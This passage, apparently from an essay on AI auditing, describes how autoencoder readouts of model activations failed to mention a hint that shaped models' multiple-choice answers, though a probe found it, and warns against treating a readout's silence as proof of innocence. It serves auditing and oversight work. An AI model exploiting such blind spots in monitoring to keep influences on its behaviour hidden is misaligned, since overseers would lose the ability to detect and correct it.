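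Treating readouts as hypotheses also doesn't help an auditor find traits that the readouts fail to mention. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint and tested whether the hint had caused each answer. A probe could find this information in the activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. An auditor who tested only the hypotheses in those descriptions would have missed the hint's influence. Šekrst and Geld warn that regulators may treat a readout as testimony and its failure to mention a problem as proof of innocence. An audit report should therefore list the hypotheses that remain untested and state how often the same readout finds a trait known to be present.
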